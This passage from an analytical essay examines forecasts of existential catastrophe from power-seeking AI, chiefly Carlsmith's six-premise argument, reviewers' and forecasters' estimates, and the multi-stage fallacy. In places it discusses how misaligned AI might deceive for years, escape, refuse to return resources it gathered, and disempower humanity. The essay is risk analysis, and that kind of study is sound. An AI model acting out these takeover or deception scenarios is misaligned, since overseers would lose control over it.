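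The institute also compared people's accuracy on the short-range questions with their views of the long-range risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. This undermines a simple argument for deferring to the superforecasters, since in this tournament more accurate people did not consider AI less dangerous. The pessimists weren't more accurate either, so the result doesn't support deferring to them.

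Superforecasters' errors have continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. Todd had forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI systems reached 94% by September.

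AI experts also made serious mistakes. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. By Todd's account, AI did so in September 2026. Forecasts made closer to the event did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in one survey for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The respondents were not specifically superforecasters, but the survey shows that people could forecast AI reasonably well a year ahead.

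This record makes the 12% estimate for AGI by 2043 look much too low. It has less effect on the low total for the six premises, because the superforecasters had already given the Timelines premise 80%. Raising that to 100% would lift the product of their medians only from 0.21% to 0.26%. Their doubts were mostly about damage and recovery, and their caution about AI's real-world effects has proved more accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and there has not been one. But ordinary economic change is a poor guide to whether people could regain control of a system working against them.

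The AGI question is more sensitive to dates. Someone who now thinks AGI is nearly certain by 2070, but keeps the superforecasters' 6% estimate of the risk if that happens, would put the overall risk by 2200 at about 6% instead of the 2.4% that the superforecasters' original answers imply. The superforecasters themselves might not keep the 6%. In the adversarial collaboration, progress in many AI capabilities was not among the things most likely to change either side's mind.

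### Samotsvety's higher figures

Not all forecasters with strong records consider the risk low. In 2022 eleven members of Samotsvety, the group Lifland belongs to, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. They took only the definition of APS systems from Carlsmith's report, gave no probabilities for its six premises, and assumed that no other catastrophe would come before such systems existed. Most of them had read the report, though some may only have skimmed it, and the group had discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. Lifland had expected a lot of skepticism, but almost everyone seemed to put the chance of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5% or more.

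The FTX Foundation had also asked the group about AGI, using the Future Fund's definition, so the group's answers can be compared with those of Beckstead and the superforecasters.

| Question | Superforecasters | Beckstead | Samotsvety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 (for Samotsvety, within 20 years) | 12% | 20% | 32% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 60% | 73% |
| Existential catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 6% | 15% | 38% |

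In the last row, Samotsvety's answer covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, including misuse, while the other two require a loss of control. Lifland also used a different averaging method. He dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds, which combines 10% and 50%, for example, into 25%. Neither difference is likely to explain the gap between 38% and 6%, especially since Lifland assigned most of his own probability to takeovers.

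The group's membership probably matters more. Samotsvety recruited mainly people with excellent records on forecasting sites, including a few superforecasters, but some members joined through social connections. Several had been closely involved in effective altruism, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously. Lifland therefore calculated a separate figure for the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before they joined. Their figure was 23%, well below the whole group's 38% but almost four times the superforecasters' figure. These five had discussed the report with the other members, so their estimates were not independent of the group's.

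Samotsvety's members also disagreed widely, with answers to the catastrophe question ranging from 4% to 98%. The lowest was below the superforecasters' median. When a commenter asked why forecasts of a similar risk on the public site Metaculus were only 2% to 2.5%, Lifland answered that probably fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI there had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. That objection did not apply to Good Judgment's forecasters, who had reviewed the report. Lifland still trusted his own group more than an average of superforecasters, but acknowledged that he was biased.

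## Objections to splitting the risk into six steps

Samotsvety's members estimated the risk of an AI takeover directly, without giving a probability to each of Carlsmith's premises. Several reviewers on the panel thought the six-premise structure itself helped push estimates too low, because multiplying six moderate probabilities gives a small number. If they are right, Carlsmith's 5% and most of the panel's estimates are too low.

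### How far each reviewer objected

Soares objected the most. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he used his own idea of a dangerous system, answered the three-premise version, and argued that Carlsmith should also have listed what humanity needs to survive. He agreed with the overall framing of the problem and called Carlsmith's analysis "a good breed of analysis", but he objected to what happens when people put numbers on the steps.

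Lifland answered all six questions but thought they led readers to underestimate the risk. He wanted Carlsmith to describe the conditions under which humanity would be safe, then ask how likely people are to achieve them. Kokotajlo also answered all six, but he worried about the multi-stage fallacy and gave an overall estimate well above the product of his answers. Anonymous 2 objected that the structure leaves out links between misaligned AI and human misuse of AI.

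Anonymous 1 wanted a simpler, less precise argument, while Nanda wanted a separate step for warning shots. Aschenbrenner found the steps less useful from Alignment difficulty onward because they don't separate subtle misalignment from the catastrophic kind. He thought the case for catastrophe depended on either a sudden jump in capability or years of coordinated deception, and he most wanted research on how likely each is. An argument based on his view would have two branches instead of a single chain of steps. Carlsmith disagreed that subtle faults and decades of deception were the main kinds of misalignment to consider.

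Garfinkel wrote that the project made sense to him, and he would have skipped only the High-impact failures step. The published summaries contain no complaint about the structure from Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad or Wallace.

The three reviewers with the highest estimates, Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland, all thought the six-step structure pushes estimates down. People who already believe the risk is high have a reason to distrust a method that makes it look low. Garfinkel's partial agreement is stronger evidence for this objection because his estimate was only 0.4%. He wrote under the published reviews that the many steps might have biased his answer downward, "even if the argument does actually have a highly conjunctive structure".

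### The multi-stage fallacy

Someone who is unsure about a claim and wants to sound reasonable will often give it a probability of around 50%. If they do this at each of *n* steps, the product is 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps give about 1.6% (1 in 64), and three give 12.5% (1 in 8). Soares noticed that Carlsmith's 5% is between these two figures and close to their geometric mean, 4.4%. He worried that the estimate came mostly from the number of steps.

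Carlsmith's answers only partly fit this explanation. The geometric mean of his six probabilities is 61%. If he had given 61% to each step of his three-premise version, he would have got 23%, but his answers multiplied to 4.6%. He lowered his probabilities when each step had to cover more, as he should have. This is weak evidence in his favor because he already knew the six-premise result when he wrote the shorter version.

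Soares's example of the fallacy is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and concluded that Trump was very unlikely to win. Soares thought Silver had overlooked that a candidate who gets through the first few stages probably has some strength that will help with the rest.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, gave the fallacy its name. Max Harms, a researcher at the same institute, quotes his list of the three mistakes behind it:

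- People don't raise their later probabilities enough after assuming that the earlier steps have happened.
- They forget that the same outcome can come about in other ways, without all the listed steps.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely.

Splitting a risk into many steps can make the overall probability too low, even if each step gets a very high probability. A commenter under the published reviews imagined adding conditions that nobody seriously doubts, such as that the vacuum of space has not collapsed into a different state. If a forecaster, out of modesty, gives each of these only 99%, adding ten of them lowers the overall probability by about a tenth.

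A long list of steps can also exaggerate disagreement. Suppose one reviewer gives every step 80% and another gives every step 40%. With three steps, their overall probabilities are 51% and 6.4%, a ratio of 8. With six steps, they are 26% and 0.4%, a ratio of 64. If reviewers don't consider the number of steps when choosing their answers, some of the wide range in the panel's estimates comes from the length of the argument.

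### When the premises share a cause

An example with invented numbers shows the mistake about conditional probabilities. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a dangerous world, where each premise has a 90% chance of being true, or a safe world, where each has a 30% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which world we live in should give the first premise 60%, the average. If the forecaster also gives 60% to each of the other five, the product is 0.6⁶, or about 5%.

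The correct answer is much higher, about 27%. It is the average of the chance that all six premises hold in the dangerous world (0.9⁶, or 53%) and in the safe one (less than 0.1%).

The forecaster was wrong to keep using 60%. If the first premise is true, we are probably in the dangerous world, because premises are true more often there. The second premise is therefore more likely, and each further premise that is true makes it more likely that we are in the dangerous world.

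| Premise | Chance of the dangerous world before this premise | Correct conditional probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 90% | 27% |

Multiplying the probabilities gives the correct result when each conditional probability is right. Carlsmith's questionnaire asked for conditional probabilities, so a careful reviewer could have avoided the error. But people can understand the instruction and still adjust too little for the premises they are told to assume. A forecaster who raises the probability to 75% after the first premise and keeps it there for the rest gets an overall probability of only 14%.

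The error can be proportionally larger when the dangerous world is unlikely. If that world has only a 10% chance, the average probability for each premise is 36%, and multiplying the six averages gives 0.2%. The true figure is 5.4%, nearly all of it from the dangerous world. A reviewer with a very low total should therefore check whether they give even a small probability to a pessimistic theory on which every premise is likely, because that theory alone may add more to the risk than their whole product.

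We can't tell from a reviewer's answers alone whether they made this mistake. Some of Carlsmith's premises are more demanding than others, so even correct conditional probabilities need not rise from one step to the next, and his own figures go up and down.

The panel's combined estimate depends on whether we average before or after multiplying. Leaving out Thorstad, nine reviewers have figures for all six premises. If we multiply each reviewer's six figures and then average the nine results, we get 19%. If we average the figures for each premise first and then multiply the six averages, we get 10%. The second method doesn't account for the fact that reviewers who gave high answers on one premise tended to give high answers on the others.

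Soares thought that Carlsmith's premises have common causes. He expected the future to surprise us. He therefore argued that if the first one or two stages somebody predicted do happen, the reasoning behind the prediction was probably sound, and we should become much more confident about the remaining stages. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested three things that might connect his premises: a fast takeoff in AI capability, a generally incompetent response from civilization, and Yudkowsky being right about AI in general.

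But he doubted that the premises are closely connected in the world itself. How hard alignment is seems to have little to do with when AI arrives or how well governments respond. He thought the premises were linked mostly through our evidence, since learning that Yudkowsky was right about one of these would make him more credible on the others. The arithmetic is the same either way, because the two worlds in the example could also be two theories.

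Carlsmith also sketched a shorter argument that uses this link directly. It combines the probability of AGI by 2070 with the probability that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right about the danger. A reader who accepts 65% for AGI and gives the pessimists a 20% chance of being right that the risk is 90% gets nearly 12% from this argument alone. According to the published summary, Kokotajlo also argued from "minimal deference to pessimists". The weakness of this approach is that it depends on a judgment about people, and a reader could just as easily defer to optimists.

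### Stated and multiplied estimates

If the six-step structure biases people downward, multiplying their answers should give a lower estimate than the one they give directly. Soares tested this on himself. His answers to a three-step version multiply to 77%, and he guessed that six steps would give less. The six figures he then chose off the cuff multiply to 69%. He had given 95% to a single premise about alignment, but his answers on Incentives and Alignment difficulty multiply to 90%. His 95% for everything after that also fell to 90% when he split it into High-impact failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe.

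His drop is small because all his figures are close to 100%, so an extra step lowers the result only slightly. He also expected to find a drop, so his example illustrates the effect more than it tests for it.

Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he stated an overall probability of 65%. He said in the comments that his real view was more pessimistic than the product, for reasons related to the multi-stage fallacy. To reach 65% while keeping his 77% for Timelines, his other five answers would have to multiply to 84%, an average of nearly 97% each. His 75% for Alignment difficulty is far below that. Either he believed his own answers were too low, or his 65% included catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises.

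In its survey, Good Judgment told the superforecasters that people might fail to assume all the earlier premises when judging each one, or might avoid extreme probabilities. It then asked whether multiplying their six answers gave a significantly different figure from a direct estimate. For most of them it apparently did not, since 13 of the 18 who gave a definite overall estimate stated roughly the product of their answers. The table shows the other five, with Soares and Kokotajlo for comparison.

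| Forecaster | Multiplied estimate | Stated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | 69% | >77% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Superforecaster Expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| Superforecaster Expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Superforecaster Expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Superforecaster Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Superforecaster Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

The agreement among the other 13 is not good evidence that the method is unbiased, because at least some of them must have calculated their totals. One gave an overall risk of 0.000009%, a number nobody reaches by intuition. Among the reviewers, Lifland wrote out the multiplication when asked for his overall estimate, and Garfinkel's 0.4% was also a product. The test needs independent estimates like Garfinkel's later guess of a couple of percent, which was about five times as high as his product.

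The largest gaps are also hard to interpret. Expert 9 put the total at 15%, but their first five answers multiply to 4%, and the chance that all six premises hold can't be higher than that. They may have been thinking of any catastrophe caused by AI, or may have answered the later questions without assuming the earlier premises. Expert 4 probably made the second mistake too. Expert 10's figures are averages of two sets of forecasts, and averaged answers need not multiply to the averaged total. Non-expert 6 gave a total lower than the product of their answers, which is the opposite of what the fallacy predicts.

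The group medians also don't clearly show whether splitting the risk into steps biases estimates downward. In the final round, the product of the superforecasters' medians was 0.2%, below their median stated estimate of 1%, which is consistent with a downward bias. But in the first round, the product was 0.9%, above the stated median of 0.3%. A product of medians combines answers from different people, so it may not match any individual's view. If we multiply each person's own first-round answers, the median for the 18 people is about 0.2%, almost the same as the median of their stated estimates.

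The questionnaire asked for the probability of catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises are true, but some people clearly counted other scenarios too. Soares said he would go above 77% partly because of scenarios that don't meet one of Carlsmith's conditions. Lifland gave separate answers with and without such scenarios, and including them raised his probability by 5 to 10 percentage points. A gap of that size between someone's stated overall probability and the product of their six premise probabilities therefore need not come from an error in reasoning.

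### Carlsmith's defense of the steps

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. His example was a prediction that, next New Year's Day, lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone judging this claim should estimate the probability of each part and multiply. The parts are still not completely independent, because if you won the lottery just before New Year's Day, you should start to suspect that the person who made the prediction has strange powers.

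Carlsmith thought a good argument should have as many steps as the claim requires, and should turn any common cause into a premise of its own. In Silver's case, that premise would have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner. He thought the case for AI risk needs at least two steps (AI arrives, and everyone dies as a result) and that three is close to the minimum. People can reasonably be unsure about when AI will arrive, whether alignment is hard and whether humanity will fail, and they can be wrong about one of these without being wrong about the others.

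Soares agreed that some arguments have this form, but he thought Carlsmith's numbers were far too low. He also thought that people need considerable skill to make their conditional probabilities extreme enough, and he saw no sign of that skill in the report.

Splitting a claim into parts can also correct overestimates. A commenter on the 2021 draft wrote that good forecasters often do this, although the commenter had never used more than four steps. In geopolitics, people tend to exaggerate the chance of dramatic events. They see a border clash and expect a war, without asking how often clashes lead to war. Going through the steps usually lowers their estimate. Carlsmith similarly argued that if nobody separates the parts of a claim, readers may not notice how much has to go right, or wrong, for it to be true.

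Another commenter on the draft was struck that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen. The commenter thought the world looked headed for a catastrophe, so a long and careful study should not end up so confident of the opposite. They accepted that high confidence is sometimes right, as when we expect not to draw a magenta ball from an urn with balls of seventeen colors. The disagreement is over whether an AI catastrophe is like one color among many or like the normal result of carrying on as we are.

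Carlsmith also doubted that his list leaves out many routes to catastrophe. Almost any story about losing the future to power-seeking AI includes enormous damage, a permanent loss of human control and a disastrous result, so he thought the last three premises exclude very little. The timelines premise is also weak, because it only requires that the systems be feasible. The main routes the list does leave out are cases where people build dangerous systems without strong incentives, or where alignment is fairly easy but they still fail at it.

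He didn't think such cases made up more than about half of the total risk. If they made up exactly half, the total would be about 10%, twice the figure from the six premises. His original adjustment was only one or two percentage points. His claim about the last three premises was also a little too strong, because he had mentioned another exception in his reply to Garfinkel, where he described AI systems outgrowing human institutions without causing any damage.

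### Starting from survival

Carlsmith tried to guard against one kind of bias by also stating his argument positively, as a case that things will go well. Soares thought this did not solve the main problem. In the positive version, humanity is safe if any one of the conditions for catastrophe fails. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance of failing will put humanity's chance of being safe at 63 in 64 with six conditions and 7 in 8 with three, which leaves the same risks as the original version, 1 in 64 and 1 in 8.

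Another reason Carlsmith gave for writing the positive version is that some people think it is virtuous to be skeptical and give a low probability to any claim they are asked about. When the claims are about things going well, this habit raises the estimated risk instead of lowering it.

Soares wanted a positive argument in which several things all have to go right. He gave an example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if three conditions hold:

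- people have at least 20 years to prepare, which has a 50% chance
- the technical problem of alignment is pretty easy, 75%
- the research community takes alignment seriously and is competent, 60%

These probabilities multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival, which implies a 77.5% risk. Soares said they weren't his own. He wanted to show that someone can answer with the same moderate uncertainty and get a very high risk, just by making survival the outcome that needs several steps.

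Carlsmith found the example helpful, but he thought the result depended mostly on the claim that humanity needs all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve a pretty easy problem. If the three conditions are independent, there is a 45% chance that exactly two hold. An even chance of survival in those cases, and no chance with fewer than two, would double the overall chance of survival from 22.5% to 45%.

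Soares had made much the same criticism of Carlsmith's list, since catastrophe may not need all six premises. Including unnecessary conditions in a list makes the outcome look less likely than it should. Carlsmith's conditions seem closer to necessary than the conditions for survival in Soares's example, which he made up quickly to illustrate the point. A more careful list for survival might do better, but nobody on the panel produced one with numbers they accepted as their own.

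Lifland's proposal comes closest to showing how one could start. He wanted forecasters to think about AI the way players think about a strategy board game, where they often aim first for a strong position, such as a set of cards that will earn a lot of points. The final goal would be a world in which aligned systems are in charge and the chance of a misaligned one taking over is essentially zero. A more modest goal would be an agreement among the main developers to slow down, with safer AI systems watching for dangerous ones while people work on alignment.

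Lifland thought the existing questions led reviewers to picture one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity. But to be safe, people have to reach a point where nobody deploys such a system. As a hypothetical example, if ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them would cause one is 65%. The real chances would not be independent, since developers copy one another's methods, but the risk still tends to grow with the number of developers. Lifland thought the difficulty of stopping all of them might justify very high probabilities on some premises, and that reviewers avoid giving such answers because the answers seem overconfident.

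Carlsmith accepted that the report could have put more emphasis on the need for a world in which nobody deploys these systems. But he thought a full account of success was too broad a task, because it would have to cover misuse of aligned AI, mediocre futures, and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them. Lifland's suggestion survives the objection because it doesn't require a full account of success, but it would still be harder to forecast than the six premises.

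### Later disputes over the charge

The dispute resumed when the philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He divided the risk into five stages, giving a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that people don't shut the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that the systems are then able to defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%.

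He knew about the multi-stage fallacy but denied committing it, because each probability assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. He added that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

Harms replied that calling a probability conditional doesn't make it a good one. He objected most to the blogger's use of an "outside view" on each step, which means judging the step from general experience rather than its details. Harms imagined someone estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. This person knows nothing in particular about a year such as 2093 and decides that 99% sounds about right for every year. Multiplying those estimates gives a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% chance that everyone dies. Splitting a question into steps can therefore exaggerate a danger as easily as hide it.

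The blogger's figures for alignment are a good place to look for the error. He gave ordinary training a 70% chance of being enough, and gave better methods the same 70% chance if it wasn't. But if ordinary training fails, alignment has turned out harder than he expected, so he should be less hopeful about the other methods. He may have already lowered the second figure to allow for this, perhaps from 90%. If he didn't, and those methods' chance of failing should be 60% instead of 30%, his total would double to 5.2%. Harms is right that calling the figures "conditional" is not a defense, but he can't prove from the numbers alone that the blogger adjusted too little.

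Harms also objected to the first stage, because the blogger's 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence includes the possibility of a global ban. Harms's institute is campaigning for such a ban. He thought it was a mistake to worry less because people might stop, since whether they stop is partly up to them.

Critics have sometimes misread Carlsmith's estimate. In one online discussion, a critic called his 5% an example of the multi-stage fallacy and said Carlsmith gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Another participant pointed out that the 80% was for strong incentives to build APS systems, a narrower category than agentic AI, and that people may try to build something without strong incentives. The critic accepted the correction.

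The participant who made it still agreed that Carlsmith had committed the fallacy, partly because an AI takeover could happen without those incentives. This person gave the premise 90% to 95%. A third participant thought even 90% was much too low, offered to bet on it, and suggested that spending of more than $1 billion a year should count as a strong incentive. The second participant replied that they had meant something much larger, and that a different kind of system might be more competitive by the time APS systems became feasible.

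Raising Carlsmith's probability for the Incentives premise from 80% to 100% would only increase his total from 5.1% to 6.4%. His 40% probabilities for Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment lower the total much more. If both had been 60%, the total would have been 11.6%. Critics who think that middling probabilities made his estimate too low would do better to argue about those two premises.

### Catastrophes that people cause on purpose

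Carlsmith left deliberate misuse out of his argument, so the six premises don't cover a dictator who uses obedient AI systems to take over the world. Anonymous 2 thought this separation hid important connections. The reviewer wasn't arguing that Carlsmith had underestimated the danger, since they put the overall risk below 0.001%.

Misuse and misalignment can have the same causes. If a company protects its computers badly, criminals may steal a dangerous model, and a misaligned model may also escape more easily. A government rushing to gain a military advantage may use AI to attack its rivals and also skip the tests that would have shown the system was unsafe. Misuse can also lead to misalignment, if someone tells a system to gather money and influence and it later refuses to give them back.

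Because of these links, it is wrong to estimate the two risks separately and add them. If each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 19% if they are independent, but only 10% if they always happen together. If misuse prompts stricter controls, as Anonymous 2 thought it might, the two could instead be less likely to occur together.

Misuse can also affect the answers to Carlsmith's own questions. A reviewer considering Disempowerment in the 2060s has to imagine that people have had access to very powerful AI, perhaps for decades, without destroying civilization on purpose. A world that has managed this may be unusually good at controlling dangerous technology, which is a reason to give a lower probability. Reviewers weren't asked to consider this, and they may have made different assumptions.

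Some people think misuse, which the six-step argument excludes, is a larger risk than misalignment. Bentham's Bulldog gave misuse an 8% probability, about three times his 2.6% for misalignment. Harms argued that it makes no difference to the victims whether a superintelligent system kills everyone by mistake or on someone's orders. That is a good reason to count misuse when deciding how dangerous AI is. The two risks may still need different remedies, because a perfectly obedient system would solve the problem Carlsmith describes but could help a dictator.
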